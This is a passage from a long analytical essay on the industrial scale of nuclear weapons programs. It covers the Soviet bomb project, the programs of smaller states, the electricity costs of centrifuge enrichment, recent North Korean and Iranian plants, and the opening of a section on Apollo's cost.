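Before F-Go began, the Navy asked a committee of physicists under Nishina whether a bomb was practical. The committee met ten times between July 1942 and March 1943. Histories often repeat its supposed estimate that enriching the uranium would take a tenth of Japan's annual electrical capacity and half of its copper output.

Many English-speaking readers know the figures from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). Rhodes's account of the committee relies on *The Day Man Lost* (1972), a popular history by the Pacific War Research Society, a group of Japanese writers. That book appeared almost thirty years after the meetings, so the estimate is best treated as a later report of what the physicists said, not as a surviving wartime calculation.

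A rough comparison with Oak Ridge makes a tenth of Japan's electricity a reasonable guess. At its peak rate, Oak Ridge used about 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours a year, equal to 6 or 7 percent of the 35 to 40 billion that Japan generated. The estimate of half of Japan's copper looks too high. Japan produced roughly 100,000 tons a year, and copper conductors with the same volume as the silver borrowed for Y-12 would have weighed about 12,500 tons, or an eighth of that. Wiring and power equipment would have added more, but probably not enough to reach half.

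Japan was short of metal for ships and aircraft, so even an eighth of its copper would have been a severe loss. The committee concluded that a bomb was possible in principle, but that even the United States would probably not build one in time to affect the war. The Navy lost interest and turned to radar. The physicists had judged Japan's prospects correctly but underestimated the United States, which tested a bomb 28 months after their last meeting.

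## The Soviet atomic bomb project

The Soviet Union began its full-scale atomic bomb project in August 1945 and tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. Its leaders knew from the start that a bomb would work. Soviet physicists could read the Smyth Report, the official American account, in Russian, and spies had supplied detailed descriptions of the plutonium bomb. But the country started with no reactor, no enrichment plant and very little uranium. The project is therefore the closest there is to a test of how much such knowledge helps a country that lacks the industry to use it.

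### Knowledge without uranium, 1942 to 1945

Soviet work on uranium formally began in September 1942 but stayed tiny during the war, with about twenty physicists and a small staff, according to the Nuclear Museum. Their leader, Igor Kurchatov, asked for 200 tonnes of uranium metal, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for a production reactor. According to Zhores Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, Kurchatov had 700 grams of uranium powder left over from before the war.

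Kurchatov was reading excellent intelligence that he could not show to his colleagues. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), David Holloway, the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), found that Kurchatov passed it on by proposing promising lines of research and suggesting ideas in seminars. The other physicists then did their own research. Richard Rhodes judged that what Kurchatov learned in 1943 was enough to speed up the program by two years.

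Despite good intelligence, the Soviet program produced no fissile material during the war. A graphite reactor like Fermi's needed much more uranium than the Soviets could get, as a reviewer in The New York Review of Books points out. Stalin and his ministers also felt no urgency, even when they knew that the Americans were about to test a bomb. The intelligence therefore achieved little by itself, but we can't tell from the wartime years what it would have achieved with Stalin's full support.

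### The Special Committee and the First Chief Directorate

Stalin gave that support on August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, when his government created a Special Committee under Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police. According to historian Evgeny Artemov's *Components of Success of the Soviet Atomic Bomb Project* (2020), the committee answered only to Stalin as head of the government and could give orders to any other agency. Its executive arm, the First Chief Directorate, ran the mines, plants and bomb laboratory under Boris Vannikov, an armaments administrator. Secret police officers watched the main sites and reported to Beria personally.

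These powers went well beyond the AAA priority rating that Groves had used. In September 1948 the Directorate wanted a site for another uranium metal plant. The motor industry ministry had already spent 60 million rubles on a car factory in Novosibirsk. The Special Committee took the unfinished factory without warning the ministry, and ordered the power authorities to supply all the electricity the plant needed, despite a regional shortage.

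The project had few financial limits. In *Nuclear Project in the National Economic Planning System* (2020), Artemov explains that builders could start work without approved designs or cost estimates, and that the state bank opened a special credit line for the project. Suppliers who failed to deliver risked prosecution. He concludes that these arrangements disrupted the rest of the economy but were the only way the project could have obtained its resources. Beria did impose some restraint. After his arrest in 1953, a former deputy accused him of being too stingy with money for new construction.

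### Mining in Central Asia and East Germany

The government ordered its first uranium mine in November 1942, at Taboshar in Tajikistan. Few people were willing to work there. Donkeys carried the ore along mountain paths in loads of 75 to 100 kilograms. At the end of 1944, the whole Soviet uranium industry employed about 500 people.

That December Stalin transferred uranium mining to Beria's secret police, who could supply forced labor. They sent deported Crimean Tatars, along with prisoners picked from other camps for their experience in mining or chemistry. By 1950 the Central Asian mines and mills employed 18,000 people, of whom 7,210 were prisoners.

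The Soviet project's uranium ore was very poor. Medvedev's figures imply that the mills needed about 5,000 tonnes of ore for each tonne of uranium they recovered, whereas the Manhattan Project's refiners got a tonne of uranium oxide from less than eight tonnes of African ore. In April 1949 the government dismissed the minister of geology for failing to find richer deposits and prosecuted some of his specialists.

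Most of the uranium came from Eastern Europe, whose share Artemov puts at 80 percent. Estimates of mine output suggest that the share rose from just over half in 1946 to nearly 80 percent in 1949, when East Germany alone produced about 770 tonnes and the Soviet Union about 280. The East German mines belonged to Wismut, a Soviet-controlled company. Medvedev reports that German prisoners of war and interned civilians did most of the work in the German and Czechoslovak mines, and that almost 50,000 prisoners of war worked there in 1948. Wismut also needed skilled workers, and *Specifics of Staffing of the Soviet Joint Stock Company Wismut* describes a drive in the Urals in the spring of 1949 to recruit miners and prospectors.

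The Soviet project relied on captured uranium until the mines could produce enough. In 1945 Soviet search teams in Germany found uranium that had come from the Belgian Congo. It fueled the first Soviet experimental reactor and provided part of the first load for the production reactor. Soviet participants later said that the captured material had saved them at least a year. The Manhattan Project had also started with Congolese ore that others had mined for other purposes.

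The Soviets also brought back people who knew how to process uranium. According to the CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent*, British intelligence reported in June 1945 that Nicolaus Riehl of the Auer Company had left for the Soviet Union with six colleagues who had made uranium metal with him. Such specialists had tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down in full.

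### Closed cities and prison labor

The Directorate built its main plants in closed cities, secret settlements that officials called by code names and residents could not freely leave. Medvedev gives these figures for three of them.

| Closed city | Purpose | Builders |
|---|---|---|
| Chelyabinsk-40 | Making plutonium | 20,376 prisoners at the end of 1947; 45,000 builders of all kinds in 1948 |
| Sverdlovsk-44 | Enriching uranium | 10,000 prisoners in August 1949; more than 18,000 in 1950–51 |
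| Arzamas-16 | Designing and assembling bombs | More than 10,000 prisoners at the end of 1947 |

Chelyabinsk-40 had 45,000 builders, slightly more than Hanford's peak construction force of 43,800. The Soviet builders already knew that such a plant could work, but they needed about as many people to build one production reactor and its chemical plant as DuPont had needed to build three of each. Differences in machinery, skill and motivation probably explain much of this, so the comparison can't isolate the value of the stolen information, but it does show that construction was still a large job with that information.

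At first, prisoners made up more than half of the project's construction force. Artemov writes that they dug foundations and laid roads well but struggled with more complex work, so managers increasingly replaced them with soldiers. Many of the soldiers had little more freedom than the prisoners. Some had been prisoners of war in Germany, and one recalled that conditions in his unit differed little from those in the labor camps. When prisoners finished their sentences, the authorities sent many of them to Magadan, in the far northeast, to keep them from revealing what they had built.

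Free employees were well paid, with a trainee at Arzamas-16 starting on almost three times the average national wage, but they faced harsh discipline. Over nine months of 1950, managers there punished 378 people, about one employee in ten, and sent 86 for trial. Workers at Hanford, by contrast, could quit and often did.

### How many people worked on it

Wellerstein mentions estimates that the Soviets used about 600,000 people to make their bomb, but he does not name the source or say whether the figure is a peak or a cumulative total. If it is cumulative, it is slightly more than the American wartime total of about half a million, and a similar share of the population. If it is a peak, it is almost five times the American peak.

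The cumulative reading is more likely. *Staffing and Recruiting in the USSR Nuclear Project* (Artemov and Vodichev, 2023) reviews a study by the historian N. V. Melnikova, who found that the nuclear industry employed more than 700,000 people in the mid-1950s, including builders but not suppliers. By then the industry was producing bombs in series, and the country had about 150 in 1954. The industry presumably employed far fewer people in 1949, when it had just made its first bomb. The uncertainty is large because nobody says whether the 600,000 includes the miners in Eastern Europe.

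The Moscow Times article *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* gives a much higher estimate, arguing that the atomic complex must have taken millions of workers. It bases this on the number of installations, but its list seems to include some that the Soviets built well after 1949.

### The burden on a war-damaged economy

The war killed about 27 million Soviet citizens, and the economy did not regain its prewar level until about 1948, according to Fomin's *Post-war economy of the USSR* (2023). Artemov reports that the atomic project took 3 percent of the country's capital investment between 1946 and 1950. He adds that the real share was higher, because this figure excludes what other ministries invested to supply the project.

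If investment took about a fifth of Soviet output, the project's 3 percent share of investment was about 0.6 percent of output, averaged over five years. The Manhattan Project averaged about 0.25 percent of American GDP from 1943 to 1946. The Soviet figure also leaves out running costs, so the Soviet burden relative to output was probably at least twice the American one.

Artemov cites rough estimates that the first bombs cost the Soviet Union and the United States about the same. In 1950 the Soviet Union produced only about 29 percent as much steel and electricity as the United States, so an equal cost would have been roughly three times the burden. Soviet prices and unpaid labor make any conversion into dollars doubtful, but this comparison and the previous one both suggest that knowing a bomb would work did not make the project cheap.

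### Four years against three

The American dates in this table start from the creation of the Manhattan Engineer District, and the Soviet dates start from the creation of the Special Committee.

| Stage | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale start | August 1942 | August 1945 |
| First self-sustaining chain reaction | December 1942 (4 months) | December 1946 (16 months) |
| First production reactor starts | September 1944 (25 months) | June 1948 (34 months) |
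| First test | July 1945 (35 months) | August 1949 (48 months) |

The Soviet project took 13 months longer than the American one, and 12 months of that difference arose before the first chain reaction. Each country then took about 32 months to test a bomb.

Part of the early gap comes from the choice of starting dates, because Fermi's team had been collecting graphite and uranium before August 1942, while Kurchatov had to wait for both. Engineers at a Moscow factory that was supposed to make pure graphite knew the specification but not how to meet it. The factory decided that the required purity was impossible and began to deliver an inferior product. Efim Slavsky, the official responsible, recalled that after the Special Committee questioned him and his colleagues, they felt as if someone had taken nooses from their necks. The factory eventually produced graphite of the required purity.

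The production reactor at Chelyabinsk-40 took about two years to build, compared with 18 months at Hanford, even though the Americans had changed their designs during construction. In January 1949, after a few months of operation, leaks forced the operators to shut it down. They had too little fresh uranium to refill it, so Beria, Kurchatov and other leaders decided to save the existing load. Over 39 days, staff and thousands of prisoners removed about 39,000 highly radioactive pieces and sorted them by hand. Official data record 2,089 cases of radiation sickness among workers during the plant's early years, but no comparable figures exist for prisoners or soldiers.

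Uranium enrichment took longer still. The gaseous diffusion plant at Sverdlovsk-44 cost billions of rubles, and in September 1949 it could not yet produce uranium of the required quality. Beria gave its managers three months and told them to start drying crusts, a Russian idiom for preparing for prison. By the end of 1950 the plant, whose technology Soviet specialists had developed largely on their own, was exceeding its planned output. The delay did not hold up the first bomb test, because that bomb used plutonium.

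### What espionage saved

Espionage helped the Soviets mainly by removing the need to choose among different approaches to the bomb. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa argued that the Soviets could not catch up by following the Americans and should find their own way to build a bomb. Beria, Vannikov and Kurchatov replied that this would raise the risk of failure and delay the bomb indefinitely, and Stalin agreed with them. The project copied a design that had already worked, so its scientists could skip many experiments and did not have to fear that the whole approach might be wrong.

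Historians agree that this help was substantial. Kirkus Reviews' review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* says he confirmed that the Soviets depended heavily on espionage. Later archival work has revealed more of the spying. Zhang (2023) notes that hundreds of documents on Soviet intelligence have come out since about 2000. According to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019), the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified Oscar Seborer as a fourth Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, but were still waiting for files that would show exactly what he worked on.

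Rhodes's estimate that espionage saved the Soviet project two years is plausible, but nobody can check it because there was no Soviet project without spies to compare. Espionage reduced the industrial work much less. Research made up only about 8 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending, so it is not surprising that the first Soviet and American bombs cost roughly the same.

Making only plutonium could in principle have saved far more, but alongside their reactors the Soviets built a gaseous diffusion plant and an electromagnetic enrichment plant that used the same approach as Y-12. They completed the first part of the electromagnetic plant in late 1950, found it much less efficient than diffusion and closed it, several years after the US Army had reached the same conclusion. Artemov explains that the project's leaders deliberately ran competing efforts to put pressure on managers. They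 also wanted an arsenal rather than a single bomb, so a second source of fissile material was useful even after plutonium had worked.

### What American intelligence saw

The Soviet project was large, but rival states still misjudged when it would produce a bomb. The CIA reports that on August 24, 1949, five days before the test, its analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The test also came most of a year before mid-1950, which they had named as the earliest possible date. American and British intelligence knew that German scientists had gone to the Soviet Union and that the Soviets were mining uranium. They could tell that a program existed, but not how far it had advanced. The case weakens the assumption that a large industrial effort always gives other states time to respond, although satellites would make plants on that scale harder to hide today.

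### The limits of the experiment

The Soviet Union was short of nuclear plants but had other industry to build on. Chelyabinsk-40 was near one of the country's largest tank-making centers, which had a big wartime power station. A country without that existing industrial base would have needed much longer to build a bomb, no matter how good its spies were.

The stolen knowledge was also incomplete. Documents could describe a reactor or specify a material, but Soviet workers still had to learn to make the parts. A superintelligent AI might have removed some of the delays after 1945 by supplying much better instructions and by diagnosing faults, such as the impure graphite or the leaking reactor, within days. It would have done less to relieve the shortage of uranium ore, because the supply depended on mining and on what the Soviets could seize.

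The largest gap in the analogy is that Soviet engineers could not redesign the production route from scratch. They were capable, but they were working with the science of the 1940s, and Stalin had told them to copy. In the 1950s the Soviets developed gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium with far less electricity than gaseous diffusion. Centrifuges were physically possible in 1945, but nobody could yet make them work on an industrial scale. The Soviet project therefore shows roughly how much industry a well-informed follower needed to take the American route, but not how much a better designer could have avoided by choosing a different route.

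## Nuclear weapons programs in smaller and poorer states

Israel, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons with economies far smaller than that of the United States or the Soviet Union. China and India were large but very poor when they tested their first devices in 1964 and 1974. Most of these states built their weapons without anything like Oak Ridge. They saved resources partly by using better technology and drawing on knowledge that others had published or sold, and partly by accepting a few bombs after a long wait, whereas the superpowers had wanted many quickly.

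### Six programs compared

The figures in this table are much less reliable than those for the Manhattan Project. Most come from officials or participants, some of whom wanted their program to look cheap, and the figures do not all cover the same things. The shares of output are rough annual averages.

| Country | Start to first device | Staff | Cost | Share of output | First fissile material | Foreign help |
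|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1955–64 | No reliable total | About $4 billion | 0.9% | Uranium, by gaseous diffusion | Soviet plans, equipment and advisers until 1960 |
| Israel | 1957 to about 1967 | About 2,700 at the Dimona site in the 1980s | $80 million for the reactor alone | 0.5% | Plutonium | French reactor and chemical plant |
| India | 1967–74 | About 75 scientists and engineers on the device | $400,000 for the device alone | Under 0.001% | Plutonium | Canadian reactor, American heavy water |
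| South Africa | 1971–79 | Up to 300 at the weapons factory | 700–800 million rand | 0.05% | Uranium, by a local process | Training, a research reactor, imported equipment |
| Pakistan | 1972 to mid-1980s | Thousands, no reliable total | $20–25 million a year for enrichment | 0.1% | Uranium, by centrifuge | European designs and parts, Chinese help |
| North Korea | About 1980 to 2006 | About 3,000 specialists | $1.1–1.5 billion | 0.2% | Plutonium | Soviet training and a research reactor |

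The historians John Lewis and Xue Litai estimated that China's nuclear weapons program cost 10.7 billion yuan over ten years. Over that period, it took about twice the share of national output that the Manhattan Project took in its peak year, and China suffered a catastrophic famine during the program.

The Indian government's figure of $400,000 is at the other extreme because it excludes the reactor that made the plutonium and the plant that extracted it. The equivalent facilities in the Manhattan Project, Oak Ridge and Hanford, accounted for 84 percent of the spending. Israel's figure is also partial. It is based on the recollection of Shimon Peres, who organized the project, that private donors gave $40 million, half the price of the reactor.

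The six programs were also slow. Even India's, the quickest, took more than twice as long as the Manhattan Project's three years.

### South Africa

South Africa is the best documented case of a small program because it gave up its weapons and then let inspectors in. President F. W. de Klerk ended the program after taking office in 1989 and revealed it in March 1993. By then South Africa had built and dismantled six weapons and begun a seventh. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, concluded that the program could make only one or two weapons a year at its peak and that it took a tiny fraction of the defense budget.

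South Africa's nuclear weapons program grew out of civilian research. In the 1950s and 1960s, South Africa sent staff to Europe and the United States for training, and the United States supplied a research reactor that opened in 1965. The country's Atomic Energy Board worked on both plutonium and enrichment. In 1969 the board dropped its own reactor design, which was taking resources from the enrichment program.

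Enrichment research began in a small warehouse in Pretoria and succeeded on a laboratory scale by the end of 1967. In early 1969 the government decided to build a pilot plant, known as the Y-Plant. It began starting up in 1974, produced its first highly enriched uranium in 1978, and had enough for one device in the second half of 1979. Its staff spent years on trial and error, and chemical losses kept output below the design figure throughout. The government kept paying for repairs and improvements because the weapons depended on the plant.

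Designing a weapon took less time and few people, with only three engineers working on the early studies. By mid-1977 the Atomic Energy Board had a device that was complete except for the uranium, and it waited about two years for the Y-Plant to produce it. Armscor, the state arms company, later took over the weapons work. Its factory opened in 1981 with about 100 employees, many of them guards and administrators, and had about 300 by 1989.

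Over its life the Y-Plant made about 400 kilograms of uranium suitable for the weapons, or roughly 33 kilograms a year. At that rate it would have needed almost two years to produce the 64 kilograms available for the Hiroshima bomb. It could have made somewhat more weapons uranium if it had not also made reactor fuel.

It is hard to say when the weapons program started. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* cites an American intelligence report that gives 1973, while de Klerk gave 1974. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the Atomic Energy Corporation, maintained that the work was on explosives for mining and had no military purpose until 1977. The date makes little difference to the cost, since both mining explosives and weapons required the Y-Plant.

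South Africa could draw on its own uranium mines, arms industry and reliable power grid. It imported machine tools, furnaces and other equipment, but it needed imports less than Pakistan or Iraq did. When it could not buy a part abroad, its engineers eventually worked out how to make it.

### Pakistan

Pakistan had much less industry. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who ran its enrichment plant, often said that the country could not make sewing needles or decent bicycles when it started work on one of the most difficult technologies in the world.

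Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, assembled the country's scientists in January 1972. A month earlier, Pakistan had lost a war with India, and the secession of Bangladesh had taken half its population. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission first concentrated on plutonium and arranged to buy a chemical separation plant from France, but France withdrew in 1978 under American pressure.

By then Pakistan had an alternative. Khan had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that uses gas centrifuges to enrich uranium for power stations. He offered Bhutto his help after India's test in 1974, and at the end of 1975 he came home with knowledge of Urenco's designs. In 1976 Bhutto gave him a laboratory separate from the Atomic Energy Commission. The laboratory enriched a small amount of uranium in 1978, and most outside analysts think Pakistan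 was able to build a bomb by the mid-1980s. Pakistan did not test one until May 1998, a few weeks after India had tested again.

Khan later put the enrichment program's budget at $20 million to $25 million a year, about 0.1 percent of Pakistan's output in the early 1980s. He had every reason to stress how cheap it was, and his figure leaves out the Atomic Energy Commission, which handled uranium mining and chemical processing and did its own weapons work. It also leaves out what Urenco and its three governments had spent developing the centrifuge. European firms supplied much of the equipment and China gave technical help, so the program relied mostly on an industrial and technical base that already existed in other countries.

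Even with the designs, Khan's laboratory needed most of a decade to build a plant that could supply weapons. Pakistani engineers had to acquire the tacit knowledge by building machines and watching them fail.

### What later programs could leave out

Published science revealed most of what was needed to design a nuclear weapon. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a few capable physicists could design a credible weapon from public information alone. The experiment employed three people with new doctorates and little or no background in nuclear physics, and it ran until April 1967 (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Nth Country Experiment*, 2019). They worked part-time and succeeded in about three years, according to a State Department notice held by the National Security Archive. Wellerstein (2012), in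 *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, describes the outcome as an official finding that essentially no design secrets were left.

That finding has limited relevance to industrial scale because Los Alamos, where the bombs were designed, accounted for only 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending. The three physicists did not have to make any fissile material, and nobody built their design.

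Importing civilian reactors saved these states far more. From the mid-1950s, the United States and other nuclear powers trained foreign scientists and exported research reactors on the understanding that buyers would use them peacefully. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied on those terms. The reactor produced 40 megawatts, compared with 250 for each of the Manhattan Project's three reactors at Hanford, but India needed only enough plutonium for one explosion.

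Small programs could also buy machine tools, pumps and instruments that the Manhattan Project had to commission from its suppliers. By the 1970s many of these were ordinary industrial goods. This lowered a program's budget, but the program still depended on as much industry to make its equipment.

Much of the remaining difference in cost from the Manhattan Project comes from more modest goals. A state that wants one bomb a year can manage with a small reactor or a pilot plant, and does not need to pay for several methods of producing fissile material at once, as Groves did.

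### How centrifuges changed enrichment

Of the six states, only Pakistan used centrifuges to make its first bomb, so centrifuges can't explain why the other five programs were small. But centrifuges did remove the main reason enrichment had needed a giant plant.

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride so fast that the heavier molecules collect toward the wall. One machine separates the isotopes much better than one stage of a gaseous diffusion plant, but handles very little gas. Engineers therefore connect many machines into a cascade, which enriches the gas step by step. The Manhattan Project dropped centrifuges in 1942 as too unreliable, and Soviet and then European engineers made them practical after the war.

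Enrichment is usually measured in separative work units (SWU), which express how much separation a plant performs. The figure depends on the amount of uranium, how far the plant enriches it and how much uranium-235 remains in the waste. In an example from Acamedia's *Uranium Enrichment*, a kilogram of uranium enriched to 3 percent takes 3.8 SWU and 6.0 kilograms of natural uranium. A plant that extracts more of the uranium-235 can make the same kilogram from 5.1 kilograms of natural uranium, but needs 5.0 SWU. A country with plenty of uranium can therefore produce the same amount with a smaller plant.

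Acamedia gives the electricity needed per SWU as about 2,500 kilowatt-hours for gaseous diffusion and about 50 for modern centrifuges, a factor of 50. Centrus Energy, an American enrichment company, claims a reduction of 95 percent, or a factor of 20, which would mean about 125 kilowatt-hours. The gap probably reflects differences between machines and in what each figure includes. Diffusion uses far more electricity because a plant has to compress the gas again at each of its thousands of stages, while a centrifuge rotor already turning in a vacuum needs little power to keep going.

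VERTIC, a London research group that studies how to verify treaties, estimates that North Korea's uranium enrichment plants can together perform 90,900 separative work units (SWU) a year.

| Method | Electricity per SWU | Needed for 90,900 SWU a year | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 2,500 kWh | 227 million kWh | 26 MW |
| Centrifuges, Centrus Energy's figure | 125 kWh | 11 million kWh | 1.3 MW |
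| Centrifuges, Acamedia's figure | 50 kWh | 4.5 million kWh | 0.5 MW |

On the lowest figure, North Korea's whole enrichment program would use about as much electricity as 630 American households like Reed's. Its machines are probably less efficient than modern commercial ones, but even several times that much electricity would be a small load compared with the 310 megawatts Oak Ridge could draw.

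The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports VERTIC's estimate that this capacity could yield about 375 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. At that ratio, enriching a kilogram takes about 600,000 kilowatt-hours by gaseous diffusion and 12,000 to 30,000 by centrifuge. Y-12, the wartime calutron plant, used about 25 million kilowatt-hours per kilogram, roughly 800 to 2,000 times as much as centrifuges. This is strong evidence that the Manhattan Project's size was not a physical necessity.

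The civilian industry also switched from diffusion to centrifuges. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* describes a centrifuge plant in southern France that replaced a diffusion plant opened in 1978 and reached a capacity of 7.5 million separative work units (SWU) a year in 2016. Doing that much work by diffusion would take over 2,100 megawatts, the output of two large reactors, while centrifuges need between 40 and 110 megawatts.

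Weapons programs operate on a much smaller scale than plants like this one. A single large power reactor needs 100,000 to 120,000 SWU a year, more than North Korea's entire estimated capacity. This small scale also helps to explain how South Africa succeeded with a process no more efficient than diffusion. Its Y-Plant averaged about 10,000 SWU a year, which at 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU would have required only about 3 megawatts.

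Centrifuges reduced the electricity and buildings needed to enrich uranium but required more precise manufacturing. A state has to make or buy thousands of nearly identical machines built from materials that are difficult to work with. Iran began work on centrifuges in the 1980s with designs from Khan's supplier network and did not announce its first enriched uranium until 2006.

### Iraq's expensive failure

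Before 1991, Iraq had oil money, foreign-trained scientists and access to published science. In June 1981 Israel bombed a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium, mainly with electromagnetic separators like those at Y-12, and later also worked on centrifuges.

Inspectors who reached Iraq after the Gulf War estimated that its nuclear weapons program had cost as much as $10 billion and employed some 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. If that cost is right, Iraq spent about 2 percent of its economic output on the program each year for a decade, several times the share that the United States spent on the Manhattan Project in 1944. The estimate may be far too high, since no published accounts confirm it, but even a tenth of it would exceed what South Africa spent on six weapons.

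In return, Iraq got only about a kilogram of enriched uranium, well short of weapon grade. The Gulf War then ended the program. American bombers hit the main plants in January 1991, and inspectors had the remaining equipment destroyed.

### Management, money or foreign supply

The political scientist Jacques Hymans, whose work centers on cases like Iraq, writes in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects states have launched since 1970 have definitively failed, and that most of the others took much longer than expected, even though hardware and knowledge were spreading. He rejects what he calls "proliferation determinism", the belief that getting the bomb is now fairly easy and that many more states will inevitably do so.

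He attributes this to management. Scientists and engineers do their best work when they can follow professional standards, admit problems and choose methods on technical grounds. Rulers in many developing countries undermine this by setting impossible deadlines, promoting loyalists and punishing people who report bad news. In Yugoslavia, Tito ordered his generals to build a bomb after India's 1974 nuclear test, but they never built one.

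China is Hymans's example of a program that worked. In his account, as summarized in a review by the Carnegie Endowment (2013), Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge, shielded the scientists from political interference and achieved a successful test after about half a decade. That half decade must be counted from the late 1950s, since Mao Zedong's government decided to seek a bomb in 1955.

China is a poor test of the theory, however, because it had several advantages at once. Its program was well managed, it spent an exceptional share of its output on the work, and the Soviet Union had supplied plans and equipment for its enrichment plant before withdrawing Soviet advisers in 1960. Any of these could account for much of the program's success.

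Spending alone explains little about which states succeeded. Iraq probably outspent both South Africa and Pakistan and got no usable weapon. Foreign help explains more. All six successful states had significant help, and the political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) that states that receive sensitive nuclear assistance are much more likely to get weapons. But Iraq also bought a great deal abroad, so foreign help seems to have been nearly necessary for a poor state, though not sufficient.

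Iraq is also a less clear case of bad management than its program's cost suggests. Two bombing campaigns interrupted the work, and inspectors thought in 1991 that Iraq might have been only a few years from a bomb. North Korea is harder for Hymans to explain, because few governments interfere more with their scientists, yet it has built a growing arsenal. He could reply that North Korea took about 25 years to reach its first test, and that the explosion was disappointingly small.

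Management therefore seems to explain how long a program takes better than whether it succeeds. Money and suppliers determine what a state can attempt. If Hymans is even partly right, much of the delay in these programs came from poor decisions and hidden mistakes, which better management could have reduced without more industrial capacity.

### North Korean and Iranian plants in 2025 and 2026

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, has had no staff in North Korea since 2009 and follows its program through satellite images and published photographs. Its August 28, 2026 report identified a two-story building at the Yongbyon nuclear complex as a new enrichment plant with room for up to 28 cascades, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). The IAEA also found signs that an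 annex at another plant, Kangson, had begun operating in January. Financial News' *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026) puts the older Yongbyon plant at 12 cascades and Kangson at about 24.

38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) measures the new building at about 120 by 47 meters. It covers about 1.4 acres, roughly a thirtieth of the footprint of K-25, the wartime diffusion plant. Experts cited in 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) think the building could produce 100 to 200 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for at least four to eight weapons by the IAEA's rule of thumb.

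North Korea built the plant quickly. Satellite images examined by CSIS, a Washington research institute, show that construction began in mid-December 2024 and that the exterior was complete by early June 2025. Kim Jong Un toured the finished plant on June 3, 2026, less than 18 months after work began. Builders completed the exterior of a further extension at Yongbyon even faster, starting in mid-September 2026 and finishing by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

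Outside analysts can measure the building to within a few meters, but their estimates of how many centrifuges it holds differ by a factor of two. One expert cited by 38 North counts about 4,600, while VERTIC's analysis, as summarized in Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*, gives about 9,184. Both estimates are based on 28 cascades, but the first puts about 164 centrifuges in each and the second about 328. The IAEA could not confirm the number of centrifuges, how well they perform or how much of the time they run.

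Iran had a larger program but had not built a bomb. Before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, it had 125 cascades with over 20,000 centrifuges at three plants, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency estimated that Iran had 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 441 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapon grade. No other state that has renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty has enriched uranium that far. Iran's leaders had not ordered the last steps toward a weapon, so its industrial capacity is a poor guide to how close it was to having one.

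The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three plants, which were easy targets because they were large and known. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that another war, which began on February 28, 2026, brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. Iran had told the IAEA on June 12, 2025, that it intended to set up a fourth plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on June 13, the day the bombing began. In November 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

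## The Apollo program and the aerospace industry behind it

In April 1961, days after the Soviet Union put the first person in space, President Kennedy asked whether the United States could beat the Soviets to the Moon. He wanted a "space program which promises dramatic results in which we could win". The goal was prestige, and reaching it in July 1969 gave the United States no decisive military advantage, so Apollo is evidence only of how large a technology project can be. American missiles could already hit Soviet cities, and the Saturn V, the rocket that sent the astronauts to the Moon, was far too large and took far too long to prepare to be a useful weapon.

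### What Apollo cost

Published totals for Apollo range from about $19 billion to $28 billion. NASA's own cost specialists once met to agree on a figure but still had discrepancies of 15 to 20 percent. In *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (2019), Casey Dreier of The Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, rebuilt the accounts year by year from the budgets NASA sent to Congress. The society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives the results.

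| Item | Cost at the time | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | $8.1 billion | $99 billion |
| Launch vehicles | $9.4 billion | $118 billion |
| Development and operations | $3.1 billion | $32 billion |
| **Direct costs** | **$20.6 billion** | **$249 billion** |
| Facilities, salaries and overhead | $5.2 billion | $60.5 billion |
| **Apollo** | **$25.8 billion** | **$309 billion** |
| Gemini and robotic lunar missions | $2.2 billion | $29 billion |
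| **Whole lunar effort** | **$28.0 billion** | **$338 billion** |

The direct costs cover the rockets, the spacecraft and the missions. Another $5.2 billion paid for launch sites, space centers, tracking stations and NASA staff. Dreier's $25.8 billion for Apollo is within 2 percent of the $25.4 billion that NASA reported to Congress in 1973. He then adds Gemini, whose astronauts practiced docking in orbit, and the robotic missions that mapped the Moon, because both served the landing, though NASA budgeted for them separately.

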